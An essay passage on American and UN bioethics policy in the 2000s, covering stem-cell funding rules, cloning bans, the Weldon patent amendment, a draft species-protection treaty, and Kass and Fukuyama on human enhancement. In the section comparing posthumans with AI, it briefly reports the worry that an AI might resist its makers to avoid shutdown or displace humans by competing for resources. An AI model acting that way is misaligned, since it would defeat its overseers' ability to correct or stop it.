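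On that measure, American follow-on work fell about 51% short in 2001, 59% short in 2002 and 2003, and 29% short from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rule can't explain much of the 2001 shortfall, because Bush announced it in August and Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it. They suspect that uncertainty after the 2000 election contributed. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also increasing their commitment to the field, so part of the later gap may come from research speeding up abroad.

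Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reached the milder conclusion that the rule had no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found American authors on 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Vakili and colleagues also find an early lag. Few papers on these cells appeared before 2004, so the lag barely affects the average for the whole period. They also cite other researchers' finding that American work on deriving new lines, which the rule targeted, did decline.

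Researchers disagree mainly about what ended the lag. Vakili and colleagues emphasise state money. California's voters approved a ten-year, $3 billion programme in 2004, and the states together provided $250 million for embryonic stem-cell research in 2007, while the NIH spent $88 million on it in 2008. But the recovery began in 2004, and New Jersey paid the first state research grant only in December 2005. Furman and colleagues instead credit private donors and foreign partners. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only partly, and papers with foreign co-authors dipped only in 2001. The timing supports Furman and colleagues' account of how the recovery started. State money probably mattered more later, since output in the states that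 funded the research diverged from output in other states only from about 2007.

Opponents delayed the research for a few years, but it then grew in places they could not control. California's programme even covered research cloning. Some states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, passed strict laws, but those states had little of this research.

Outright prohibition seems to have had a larger effect. Vakili and colleagues grouped ten countries, including Germany and Italy, whose restrictive policies typically made some or all of the work illegal. Those countries produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells, but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The comparison is rough, because countries that pass such laws may already have had less enthusiasm for the research.

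### Reprogrammed cells

In August 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reported that adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells made them behave like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his group and Thomson's each did much the same with human cells. The method destroys no embryos, and it made the political fight much less urgent.

Supporters of the limits could reasonably feel vindicated. When Bush signed his first veto, a few weeks before Yamanaka's mouse paper appeared, he mentioned reprogramming skin cells. With his second, he ordered the NIH to pursue methods that spare embryos. The Lamp's *Homo Biotechnicus*, an admiring look back at the 2001 speech, concedes that the limits mattered little as policy, and calls Obama's reversal "largely ceremonial" because scientists had other sources of cells by then. If so, refusing to fund the destruction of embryos did patients very little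 harm.

The opposite reading is that embryo research made the discovery possible. Yamanaka looked for his genes among those known to be active in embryonic stem cells, mostly from mice. Thomson had spent years learning to grow human embryonic stem cells, and biologists needed embryonic cells to check whether the reprogrammed ones matched. The American rule did not apply in Kyoto, so it did not push Yamanaka toward the idea. But Japan had strict rules of its own, which may have made an alternative more attractive there.

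The dependence on embryonic cells is hard to deny, but it is a much stronger argument against a total ban than against Bush's policy, which did not restrict mouse research and allowed federal funding for work on existing human lines. Calling Obama's order "ceremonial" also goes too far, because the NIH approved new embryonic lines within a year of it and funded work on them.

Bush's enthusiasm for reprogramming is also good evidence that his policy was meant to protect embryos. Reprogramming answered the objection about embryos but did not address Kass's larger objection. Someone who fears designed children should worry about a skin cell that can turn into any tissue at least as much as about an embryonic cell. Scientists have since used reprogrammed mouse cells to make eggs and sperm that produced live pups.

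### Patents, fetal tissue and hybrids

In July 2003 Dave Weldon, the sponsor of the House cloning ban, added one sentence to a spending bill. It barred the patent office from spending money to issue patents "on claims directed to or encompassing a human organism". He was reacting to news that scientists had put cells from male embryos into female ones and reportedly hoped to patent the result. The patent office had announced in 1987 that it would refuse patents on human beings, and according to Weldon it had never granted one. He wanted Congress to endorse the policy so that no court could strike it down. *America Invents Act* (Smith 2011) reprints Weldon's speeches.

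The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, fought the amendment. It complained in *New Patent Legislation Sets Dangerous Precedent And Stifles Research* (2003) that "human organism" was undefined and might cover many useful products. According to National Right to Life News, BIO also argued in a memo that a genetically modified embryo should be patentable because it reflected human intervention. Weldon replied that the embryo would then remain somebody's invention at every later stage of its life. His argument does not depend on an embryo having a right to life, and it comes closer to Kass's fear of manufactured children than anything else in these laws. The President's Council had questioned a patent official on the subject a year earlier.

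Bush signed the rider in January 2004. National Right to Life and its allies defended it each year until Congress wrote it into permanent patent law in September 2011, as Lex Vivo's *Weldon Amendment Welded Onto The Patent Act* (2011) describes. It is Weldon's most durable win, but it restricts very little. According to a statement that House Judiciary chairman Lamar Smith put in the Congressional Record (2011), inventors may still patent stem cells and methods for creating or modifying human organisms, including the cloning technique itself. A company could therefore patent a method of engineering children, though not the children themselves. The argument about manufactured people probably helped the amendment, but anti-abortion groups kept it in force, and if Congress had mainly feared engineered children, it would have restricted the methods.

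According to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act passed the Senate 100 to 0 and the House 425 to 0. Bush signed it on the day of his first veto. The act forbids anyone to knowingly accept fetal tissue from a pregnancy begun to supply it, or to accept tissue from a human embryo or fetus grown in an animal's uterus. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Fetus Farming Prohibition Act of 2006* (2006), supporters pointed to a company that had grown cloned cow fetuses for three or four months to harvest their livers, but they named no one doing this with human fetuses. Diana DeGette, a sponsor of the bill Bush was about to veto, voted for the act but called it "completely unnecessary" because selling fetal tissue was already a crime, and she thought its purpose was to give Bush political cover.

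She was probably right about the timing. Supporters spoke of human dignity and objected to treating unborn children as commodities, which are anti-abortion themes. The clause about animals is a partial exception because it protects a boundary between species as well as the fetus. It passed without opposition in a bill that did not require working scientists to give up anything they were doing.

A bill about that boundary alone, the Human Chimera Prohibition Act, did worse. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 July 2005, according to the bill tracker Legilist, and got no further, although Bush asked Congress to ban human-animal hybrids in his 2006 State of the Union address. The bill depended less than the other measures on what an embryo is, so it might have attracted people who supported abortion rights but disliked the idea of altering the species. Because it never reached a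 vote, no one had to explain opposing it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how many legislators agreed with it, though it suggests that few considered it urgent.

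## The proposed treaty to protect the human species and the UN vote on cloning

Before the chimera bill, which would have protected the boundary between people and animals, three American-based lawyers had proposed a treaty to protect the boundary between people and whatever might come after them. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) contains their draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which they had revised after a conference at Boston University the previous September.

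States that joined would have to prohibit anyone from starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm that someone had deliberately altered in a heritable way. They would also have to regulate fertility clinics and embryo laboratories. They could not exempt themselves from any part of the treaty. Annas and colleagues wanted starting either kind of pregnancy to become an international crime, but they left the details of enforcement for later and mostly expected the monitoring body to identify and denounce violators.

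Both bans begin at pregnancy, so each country could still decide whether to allow research cloning, which avoided the dispute that had stopped Congress. Kass feared that laboratories would stockpile cloned embryos. To prevent this, Annas suggested outlawing the freezing of cloned embryos and the sale of eggs, and keeping fertility doctors out of the research. Unlike Weldon's bill, the draft treaty would also have covered He Jiankui's work.

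The lawyers borrowed the precautionary principle from environmentalists. If the law forbids a dangerous activity from the start, anyone who wants to do it must first persuade legislators that it is safe. They also thought that only a body representing everyone on the planet could legitimately decide to alter the species, and that the United Nations was the only candidate.

### Would posthumans and humans fight?

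Annas and colleagues thought the danger to mothers and children was enough to justify the treaty, but they emphasized an argument that they felt others had neglected. Once people can clone, they argued, somebody will try to improve the copied genome. If the attempt succeeds, a new species or subspecies will appear, whose members will probably regard ordinary people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people may foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction because either outcome would be genocide. Annas had made the same case, and admitted that it might seem overblown, in a speech written for the World Conference against Racism in September 2001.

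This argument is closer than any other made against biotechnology in this period to the claim that AI successors would displace us. Kass and Fukuyama mainly feared what people would lose by changing, while Annas and colleagues feared that most people would stay as they were and that somebody stronger would kill them. Anyone who objects to being killed can accept that argument, even if they don't think that embryos have rights or that cloning is repugnant. The argument also allows for violence between groups that would both prefer peace, if each expects the other to attack. Some people have a similar worry about AI, that it would resist its makers because it expected them to shut it down.

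The two cases differ in how the stronger party comes to exist. Posthumans would start as babies, usually with ordinary parents, and would take about twenty years to grow up. An AI would have no human relatives and could copy itself. Warnings about AI also don't usually depend on the AI having contempt for humans, because it could push people aside by competing for the same resources. The physicist Stephen Hawking predicted a similar outcome from genetic engineering, writing that unimproved people would be unable to compete and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

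Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, quotes Hawking and disputes both stages of the argument. Bostrom co-founded the institute that owns the journal, but the biological facts don't depend on the institute's views. Any two people differ at about three million places in their DNA, and a person and a Neanderthal differed at about three times as many. Parents who wanted stronger or more musical children would change far fewer. Different parents would also choose different traits, and their children would still have children with everyone else. A separate species would emerge only if a government controlled reproduction for a very long time or deliberately made the two groups infertile with each other.

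This is a good reply to the claim about a new species, but the fear of violence doesn't depend on that claim. Violence might break out even if enhanced people were only a recognisable caste. People have enslaved and massacred members of their own species throughout history, and Kornienko concedes that racists have treated other groups as subspecies with no genetic basis.

Kornienko responds to the worry that such a caste would turn violent by pointing out that mathematicians and professional basketball players have extraordinary abilities and have not formed supremacist movements. The comparison is weak, because basketball players do not command armies or pass on their position as a class. Colonial conquest is a better comparison, and the side with better weapons often did what Annas describes. Even so, many countries that could easily destroy a weaker neighbour live in peace with it. Unequal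 power makes such violence possible, but laws, profit and fear greatly affect whether it happens. So Annas and colleagues were justified in calling genocide a risk, but not in calling it predictable.

They also presented the risk as a matter of human rights. Fenton (2007), in *Genetic enhancement*, objected that anyone who appeals to human rights must show that an actual violation will occur, and that Annas had not done so. Editing an embryo enslaves nobody, and if an enhanced person later did enslave someone, the slavery would be the violation. That seems right, though governments do restrict some weapons because of what people are likely to do with them. Annas could make that kind of argument, but he would have to show how likely the violence is, and calling it a rights violation doesn't show that. His draft also derives human rights from "our common humanity", which leaves it unclear what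 rights a posthuman would have. Bostrom replied that posthumans could have dignity too.

Even if the danger is real, the treaty might not prevent it. Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and technology at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. That incentive may be weaker than he thought, because a government that wanted a cleverer workforce would wait decades for one. But a single country with permissive clinics could serve rich customers from other countries. Only people who could afford to travel would then have access to enhancement, which would create something close to the hereditary elite that the treaty was meant to prevent. The treaty might have usefully delayed heritable enhancement for a long time, but the draft did not restrict embryo selection, drugs or brain implants,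 so it could not have blocked every route to a posthuman.

### The Center for Genetics and Society

The Boston conference drew more than 140 people, including environmentalists, disability-rights campaigners and advocates for indigenous peoples. A speaker from Physicians for Human Rights explained how campaigners had won the treaty against landmines. The Center for Genetics and Society was one of the sponsors. Its director, Richard Hayes, had worked for the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group.

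*The New Technologies of Human Genetic Modification* (2002), a Center for Genetics and Society briefing for political leaders and activists, sets out the campaign's case most clearly. The Center asked for national and global bans on reproductive cloning and heritable modification, and for regulation of everything else. It argued that couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease could nearly always test embryos made by IVF and implant a healthy one, so only parents who wanted to give a child genes that neither of them carried would need heritable modification. This argument was more useful than Kass's case against cloning because it explained why a ban would do patients very little harm.

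The briefing also quotes enhancement advocates under the title "The Specter of a New Eugenics". James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, asks what would be wrong with adding genes to make better human beings. The philosopher Gregory Pence wonders whether parents might choose a type of child as breeders match a dog to a family. Stock compares new chromosomes to software upgrades. James Hughes, a transhumanist, defends a right to choose a child's characteristics from a catalogue. The Center quotes Glayde Whitney on the same pages, though he wrote the foreword to a book by the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Grouping the others with him was unfair to them, whatever one thinks of their views.

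The Center relied most on Lee Silver, a molecular biologist at Princeton. Silver had predicted that a tenth of Americans would become a "GenRich" class that controlled the economy and the media, and that they would eventually be unable to breed with the "Naturals" who worked for them. According to the Center, advocates "celebrate" such a future. Silver did argue that a free society would struggle to justify restricting the technology, but he was mostly making a forecast. The briefing also reprints his later remark that a "severed humanity" could be the legacy of unfettered global capitalism, which sounds more like a warning. Because Silver favoured the technology and still expected this outcome, his prediction is better evidence that enhancement would increase inequality than that anyone wanted two species.

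The only material on organised transhumanism is two pages of excerpts from a paper by Hughes and a list of proposed enhancements from an Extropy Institute conference. The Center remarked that the ideology might strike most people as bizarre but was attracting sophisticated supporters. In the paper, Hughes urges transhumanists to give up their libertarian roots and accept government action on safety and equality. He also reports that the World Transhumanist Association had considered how posthumans might treat humans, and had recommended stable democracies and international law. Hughes expected that global police would have to protect humans and posthumans from each other. So some transhumanists took the danger of conflict seriously, but they wanted institutions to manage it rather than a ban.

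### The alliance against cloning

Like Kass, the left's campaigners had to choose where to begin. The Washington Post (2002) pointed out that a government could ban genetic enhancement without stopping cloning research. But some activists thought the cloning debate gave them an opportunity that might not come again, so they joined it alongside anti-abortion conservatives. *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* (Abate, 2001) had reported after the House vote that both camps thought clones would lead to designer babies.

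In January 2002 Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran critic of biotechnology, circulated a statement supporting a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. Nearly seventy people signed, including the writers Norman Mailer and Naomi Klein and the historian Howard Zinn. The *Statement in Support of Legislation to Prohibit Cloning*, which appears in The Nation, cites the health risks to women who sold their eggs, companies' patents on embryos, and the prospect of "commercial eugenics", but does not mention posthumans.

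Conservatives found the support of left-leaning groups useful. Richard Doerflinger, an official of the Catholic bishops' conference, told National Journal that these groups had added arguments that did not rely on the pro-life case. Senator Sam Brownback cited his environmentalist allies on television, and National Right to Life mentioned them in advertisements aimed at two Democratic senators.

Several signatories backed away from the statement when a reporter called them for The American Prospect's *Sins of Petition*. Zinn asked the reporter to explain the difference between stem cells and cloned embryos, then said he regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues". Quentin Young, a former president of the American Public Health Association, said he had misread the statement, and had since signed a petition defending research cloning. Two others could not remember signing.

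The Center for Genetics and Society wrote a milder letter asking the Senate to ban cloned children but place only a moratorium on research cloning. More than a hundred people had signed by March, according to the press release *As Vote Nears, 100 Liberal Leaders and Experts Tell U.S. Senate* (2002). But The American Prospect complained that the letter gave no date or condition for ending the moratorium. Two prominent academics withdrew their names, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer decided the letter had brought him too close to Brownback's position. The Sierra Club, Planned Parenthood and the National Organization for Women had stayed out of the dispute.

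It is hard to find a vote that the alliance changed. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counted 21 House members who usually supported abortion rights but backed Weldon's bill. They backed it six months before Rifkin's statement, and it would have passed comfortably without them. The Senate never voted on it. The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics* had predicted that biotechnology would keep loosening old political loyalties, but the statement's signatories returned to theirs within weeks, once they understood that they had endorsed criminal penalties for medical research.

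### The United Nations, 2001–2005

The treaty had a better chance at the United Nations. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly to take up a treaty against reproductive cloning only. They wanted to secure the ban that everyone accepted and leave research cloning and heritable modification for a second round. They were not trying to protect research cloning, which both countries banned at home. Annas and colleagues thought this might be the only practical approach.

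About eighty countries attended the first meeting, in February 2002, and almost all supported the plan. The United States would accept a treaty only if it outlawed research cloning too. By autumn 2003, two camps had formed, as they had in Congress. A resolution for a total ban, based on a draft by Costa Rica, had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy, Spain and Nigeria. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten other countries sponsored a rival text that would have let each state set its own policy on research cloning.

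The committee voted on neither proposal. On 6 November 2003 Iran, acting for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in November 2004 delegates avoided another divisive vote by giving up on a treaty and starting work on a declaration that Italy had drafted.

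The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The phrase could mean that all cloning is incompatible with them, or that states should ban only the kinds that are. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) records how delegates read it. Britain voted against because the text could imply a total ban. Russia voted in favour but hoped that states would still permit research cloning. Canada and Norway voted against although they banned both reproductive and research cloning at home, Norway because it saw no merit in a non-binding text. The vote is therefore a poor measure of what governments thought about cloning.

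The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. France, which had started the process, voted against the declaration, and Germany voted for it. The declaration was a non-binding resolution, not a treaty, so some later accounts are wrong to say that countries "ratified" it. The Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban* reported that the Bush administration claimed a victory. Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning said they would continue it. The existing binding international rules, in the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention and its protocol on cloning, were older than these talks.

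A narrow treaty was probably achievable in 2002, and the demand for a total ban was the main obstacle. Rifkin's signatories had endorsed a total ban in Washington, and the same demand helped defeat the treaty that others on the left wanted. The treaty would have changed little in the short run, since nobody could clone a person. For anyone worried about posthumans, the greater loss was that the second round of talks, on heritable modification, never took place. All that remained of it was a clause asking states to prohibit genetic engineering that "may be contrary to human dignity", and the clause did not identify any. When delegates explained their committee votes in February 2005, they argued about embryos, medical research and national sovereignty, and none of them mentioned a new species.

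## The case against human enhancement and why it produced no law

When Kass and Fukuyama wrote about drugs, implants and engineered genes that would improve healthy people, they were mainly arguing against a posthuman future. Most of these technologies destroy no embryos, so the anti-abortion movement had little reason to support or oppose them. If fear of a posthuman future were enough to produce a law, it should have produced one against these technologies.

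### Kass's evangelists

In *Brave new biology*, a lecture in Spain, Kass (2006) described "new creators" honing their skills in leading laboratories while in the street "their evangelists are zealously prophesying a post-human future". The passage seems to date from his 2002 book, because a review in Humanitas quotes the words that lead up to it.

Kass did not say who the evangelists were. He came closest when he described the technology's supporters as a few scientists, their financial backers, and a crowd of science fiction enthusiasts, futurologists, "immortalists" and libertarians. That description fits the Extropians well, but also many people who had never heard of them. The one enthusiast he quoted on the subject was James Watson, whom he had already quoted against cloning in 2001.

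Kass later used the movement's own name. In a lecture at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group in Washington, he warned that a new field of "trans-humanist" science was working to redesign human nature, as Reason's *On Human Dignity* reported. In the published version, *Defending Human Dignity*, Kass (2008) complains that transhumanists cannot describe the posthuman they hope for and have no standard for judging it better than a human being. It is fair to ask this of anyone who wants to replace something. But he still named nobody, and it is hard to say which scientists he meant. He may have been thinking of a National Science Foundation report on combining biotechnology, computing and brain science to improve human performance.

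The President's Council on Bioethics had quoted that report in its own study of enhancement, *Beyond Therapy* (2003). *Beyond Therapy* also quotes Watson, and a prediction by Gregory Stock that future humans will think our era primitive because people lived only seventy or eighty years. It names Stock and Lee Silver only in the notes. The Center for Genetics and Society had used Watson, Stock and Silver to alarm the left.

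The Council thought such confident predictions helped explain the public's unease, but it did not think the enthusiasts were driving the technology. It wrote that researchers were developing these drugs and techniques to treat disease, and that healthy people would then want them too and companies would be eager to sell them. Kass said in Spain that free people with free markets could reach Huxley's world without deciding to. If he was right, persuading every transhumanist to give up their beliefs would have changed very little.

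### If everything works

Kass (2003) had set out his argument that spring in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, and much of it reappears in the Council's report. He first sets aside the usual objections. Enhancement may be unsafe, but free people often accept risks for something they want. The rich may get it first, but he finds it odd to call something dehumanising and then complain that the poor will miss out. He takes coercion more seriously. If most children were taking a memory drug, parents who refused it might look neglectful. Still, he asks what would be wrong even with a drug that was safe, available to everyone and freely chosen.

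Michael Sandel, who served on the Council with Kass, had argued that people who want to remake themselves fail to appreciate that their talents are a gift. Kass agreed, but thought gratitude was not enough to decide which gifts to keep, because nature also gives us smallpox and malaria. He said we also need to know which parts of human nature are good, so his case depends on being able to identify them.

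He also objects to means that change a person in a way they can't understand as their own doing. Someone who becomes braver by facing frightening things can see how the practice led to the courage, while someone who takes a pill for fear just notices that the fear has gone. He doesn't object to artificial means in themselves. People have always used tools, and he accepts a drug that steadies a neurosurgeon's hand, since the surgeon still supplies the skill. Kass admits that alcohol and caffeine work in the same way as the fear pill, but replies that we take them in social settings that give them a meaning. This distinction seems weak to me, since people drink coffee alone at their desks and could easily build customs around a pill.

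His last objection is to the goals themselves. The Council organised its report around four wishes that nearly everyone has, and asked what people might lose if each one came true.

| Wish | Possible means | What the Council feared |
|---|---|---|
| Better children | Testing and choosing embryos; drugs that control behaviour | Parents would treat children as products and control them too closely |
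| Superior performance | Muscle genes, steroids, stimulants | Achievements would no longer belong to the person |
| Ageless bodies | Treatments that slow ageing | People would live less seriously and care less about the next generation |
| Happy souls | Drugs that dull memories or lift mood | Feelings would no longer match what people had done or suffered |

The argument is probably strongest on memory. Doctors were studying drugs that dull the emotional force of a terrible memory if taken soon after the event. Kass accepts that such memories can be crippling, but he thinks a witness should remember a murder as horrible, and that someone who has done something cruel should be troubled by it. The culprit clearly loses something by taking the pill, even if it is perfectly safe. But a law against this would be very hard to write, because a traumatised soldier would take the same pill, and officials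 would have to ask each patient why they wanted to forget.

### Living much longer

The President's Council on Bioethics worked out the example of life extension most fully. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 48 years in 1900 to about 78 in 1999, mainly because fewer people died young. Eliminating diabetes, cancer and all cardiovascular disease would have raised it only to about 90. The Council was therefore more interested in a treatment that slowed ageing itself, and assumed for the sake of argument that it worked and nearly everyone took it.

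The Council granted that people would gain a lot from longer lives. They could start second careers, finish more of what they began, and perhaps fear death less while it was far away. But the Council thought that people take their work and their promises seriously partly because they know their time is short. Someone with another century to live could put nearly everything off, and a couple might hesitate to promise eighty or a hundred years of fidelity. People might also want fewer children, since having children is one way of coming to terms with death, though some members doubted this. Death might also become harder to accept. Kass quotes Montaigne, who found that illness loosened his attachment to life, and infers that people who stayed vigorous to the end would find it harder to let go.

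Most of these arguments against longer lives would also have applied to the thirty years of life expectancy that Americans gained in the twentieth century, which Kass does not want to reverse. The Council replied that those gains are a poor guide because nobody has yet lived beyond the existing maximum of about 122 years. That may be true, but a life of 160 years would still end, and people who expect to live to 80 already put things off.

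Kass has a better argument about the generations. He asks why the old would make way for the young if they never slowed down. Each surgeon or professor who stays on for another forty years may be better off, but the people waiting for their jobs are worse off, and in time everyone has to wait. Kass calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which individually reasonable choices leave everyone worse off. Governments often legislate against harms of that kind, but retirement rules or term limits would deal with this one without requiring anyone to die sooner.

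Kass concedes that it would be hard to object to one person choosing three more healthy decades. First Things' *Thinking About Aging* raises the difficulty from the conservative side: if doctors may cure the diseases of old age one by one, why shouldn't they slow the ageing that makes people vulnerable to all of them?

### Fukuyama's Factor X

While Kass mostly asked what makes a life good, Fukuyama asked in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) what makes people equal. Humans differ in strength, intelligence and much else, yet liberal democracies give them the same basic rights. Fukuyama thought all humans must share something that entitles them to respect, which he called Factor X. He considered reason, language, consciousness, moral choice and the emotions, and concluded that Factor X was the whole set of human traits working together rather than any one of them.

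He concluded that altering part of the set could be dangerous even if it looked like an improvement. If some people no longer shared everyone else's nature, the reason for giving everyone the same rights would be gone. In an extract on Beliefnet, he adds that human nature limits which political systems can work, so a technology that changed it could damage liberal democracy. He expected the harm to be easy to miss because it might come with a benefit, as when a medical treatment lengthens life but dulls the mind. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were obviously dangerous, so governments controlled them from the start.

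Fukuyama's Factor X has to be loose enough to include every human being. Some people cannot speak, and some have little capacity for reasoning or moral choice, and Fukuyama did not want to deny them rights. But if a person can lack one of these traits and still have Factor X, it isn't obvious why a person with a better memory would not have it. A definition strict enough to exclude enhanced people would probably exclude some disabled people too.

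Another conservative, the Council adviser Adam Wolfson, thought that equality needed no biological foundation. In The New Atlantis' *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology*, he recalls Thomas Hobbes's argument that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so we must treat them as equals even if nature made them unequal. Wolfson wanted to stop politicians from resting equality on genetics, as Bill Clinton had done when he celebrated the finding that all humans share 99.9% of their DNA. But Hobbes's argument also suggests that equal rights could survive some changes to human nature, provided that the altered people still needed peace with everyone else. If they became too powerful to need it, they would lose this reason to treat others as equals, and Fukuyama's worry would return.

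The FDA mainly judges whether a treatment is safe and effective, and many federal rules on research apply only to people who take federal money. Fukuyama therefore proposed a new agency that could also weigh ethical objections and would have authority over private laboratories and clinics. It would generally permit therapy and restrict enhancement, while Congress would ban reproductive cloning outright. He later developed the plan with the policy researcher Franco Furger in *Beyond Bioethics*, drawing on the British authority that licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. This version concentrated on reproduction and would have done little to regulate drugs for memory or ageing, and Congress created neither agency.

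Not all conservatives wanted to rely mainly on regulation. Wolfson accepted that regulators had a role, but he preferred to engage the public through ordinary politics and to have a few absolute bans. He suggested banning, for example, human cloning, choosing a child's sex for non-medical reasons, and perhaps giving drugs like Ritalin to children below a certain age.

### Why nobody legislated

The President's Council on Bioethics (2003) did not ask for a law. It held 22 public sessions on enhancement, each ninety minutes long, and then described the spirit of its report as "educational". In the letter that accompanied the report, the Council told President Bush that it hoped to raise public awareness, and it requested no specific action. *Beyond Therapy*, a review from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, remarks that a national body had produced more than 300 pages without any policy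 recommendations.

Bush had instructed the President's Council on Bioethics to inquire into the meaning of new technologies and to provide a forum for discussion, which it could do without recommending laws. But it had recommended laws on cloning the year before, under the same instructions. The members seem to have held back on enhancement because they did not know what to recommend. The Council wrote that what to do about companies that would stimulate demand for these drugs was "far from clear".

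One difficulty was finding a line between therapy and enhancement. Fukuyama thought regulators could draw it well enough in practice, but the Council rejected it as a guide to right and wrong. If doctors give growth hormone to the shortest children until they reach average height, the Council argued, the children who used to be average become short and can ask for the same treatment. The line also fails to match people's moral judgements. Helping a sixty-year-old keep playing professional ice hockey restores a lost ability, but the Council thought it might still be a dubious use of medicine.

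But a blurred line between treatment and enhancement does not prevent a law. Since 1990 it has been a federal crime to distribute human growth hormone for anything except a disease or another recognised medical condition. In July 2003, three months before *Beyond Therapy* appeared, the FDA approved the hormone for healthy children who are very short for no known reason. Congress could write the distinction into law, but the range of approved medical uses then grew, much as one would expect from the Council's example. That expansion is a good reason to doubt that a general ban on enhancement would have held. It doesn't explain why nobody passed the narrower bans that Wolfson had in mind, which did not require a theory of enhancement.

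Another explanation is that there was nothing to ban yet. The Council wrote that genetically engineered designer babies were "not in the offing" and that no existing treatment slowed human ageing. Fukuyama admitted that nobody could significantly alter human nature, and perhaps nobody ever would.

In The New Atlantis' *Human Nature is Here to Stay*, the political scientist Larry Arnhart argues that enthusiasts and critics both give enhancement technology too much credit. Complex traits depend on many genes, which interact with each other and with chance events in a person's life, so anyone who tries to improve one trait is likely to damage others. Prozac raises the level of serotonin, a chemical messenger, and the brain responds by producing less of it or becoming less sensitive to it. Genes that make us vigorous when young may also make us age. Arnhart also points out that Bill McKibben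 had relied on a 1998 report of a gene linked to intelligence, which the scientist responsible withdrew in 2002 after failing to repeat the result.

Geneticists have since found many variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect, as Arnhart would have expected. Despite these small effects, companies now offer to rank IVF embryos by predicted intelligence.

His other argument is less convincing. He says people will use biotechnology to satisfy desires they have always had, such as to care for their children, and so will not abolish human nature. But Kass was worried about exactly those desires. The contraceptive pill also served an old desire, and it changed family life a great deal without changing anybody's genes.

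The enhancements that frightened people mostly did not exist, but others were already on sale. The Council mentioned cosmetic surgery, stimulants, mood-altering drugs and the selection of a child's sex, and noted that Americans had spent about a billion dollars on baldness drugs in 2002, roughly ten times the amount spent on research into a cure for malaria. Legislators could have restricted any of these, but the people using them were voters who liked them.

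Enhancement had none of the features that had made cloning look easy to ban in 2001, such as weak demand and little investment. In 2006 Kass told his audience in Spain that strong economic interests favoured speed and none favoured caution, and that democracies had almost no experience of slowing down a biomedical technology. A cloning ban had been meant to give them that experience.

The campaign against enhancement also lacked the allies who had won the other votes. Wolfson wrote that many anti-abortion conservatives worried less about designer babies than about abortion, and that some thought cloning for research was worse than cloning to produce a child. Kass later complained that certain pro-lifers seemed hardly to mind if babies were cloned or born in bottles, as long as no embryo died. These were the people who had kept Dickey-Wicker and the Weldon patent amendment in force year after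 year. On the left, the Center for Genetics and Society was content to have enhancement drugs regulated. No large organisation made it a priority to stop a safe memory pill. Consumer demand and the lack of allies probably explain the absence of a law better than the missing definition does, since Congress has often legislated with poor definitions when enough people wanted it to.

### The end of the Council

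Obama disbanded the Council in 2009, within months of taking office. He replaced it with a commission under Amy Gutmann, president of the University of Pennsylvania, which was meant to give more practical guidance. He had no rule on enhancement to reverse. *Dignity and Our Biotechnological Future*, published in First Things, defended the old Council's willingness to air moral conflict, in contrast to the expert consensus its author expected from Obama. Gutmann's commission finished its work in 2016, and no president had appointed another by 2024, according to The Lamp.

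Conservatives have disagreed about the value of the Council's work. Wolfson, writing while it was still in progress, was "not terribly enamored" of the most radical criticism, which treats biotechnology as an ideology that distorts what is human. He doubted that conservatives would win many of the coming battles. The Lamp ranks *Beyond Therapy* above the cloning report and considers the Council's work the high point of American public philosophy.

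The Lamp partly blames the Council's lack of influence on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which drew the country's attention away from biotechnology a month after Bush announced the Council. That can't be the main reason, because Congress passed two stem-cell bills and the Fetus Farming Prohibition Act in 2006 and 2007, when the country was fighting two wars. The Lamp also blames the long conflict over abortion, which led Americans to judge every question in bioethics by its effect on abortion rights. This fits the record better, since the measures Congress passed were the ones the anti-abortion movement cared about.

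## How transhumanists answered

Transhumanists took *Beyond Therapy* more seriously than Congress did. In February 2004, four months after the report appeared, the Extropy Institute (2004) invited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Gregory Stock and others to rebut it in a two-week online debate called the Vital Progress Summit. The institute's president, Natasha Vita-More, said that nobody had the right to make people grow old and feeble.

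That September Fukuyama gave the movement a much larger audience. The magazine Foreign Policy had asked eight writers which idea would most endanger human welfare if people embraced it, and he chose transhumanism.

### The exchange over equality

Fukuyama (2004) admitted in *Transhumanism* that the movement is tempting to dismiss as a cult that takes science fiction too seriously. Like Kass, he worried more about ordinary medicine, and thought a society might accept the transhumanist programme in small pieces without believing in it.

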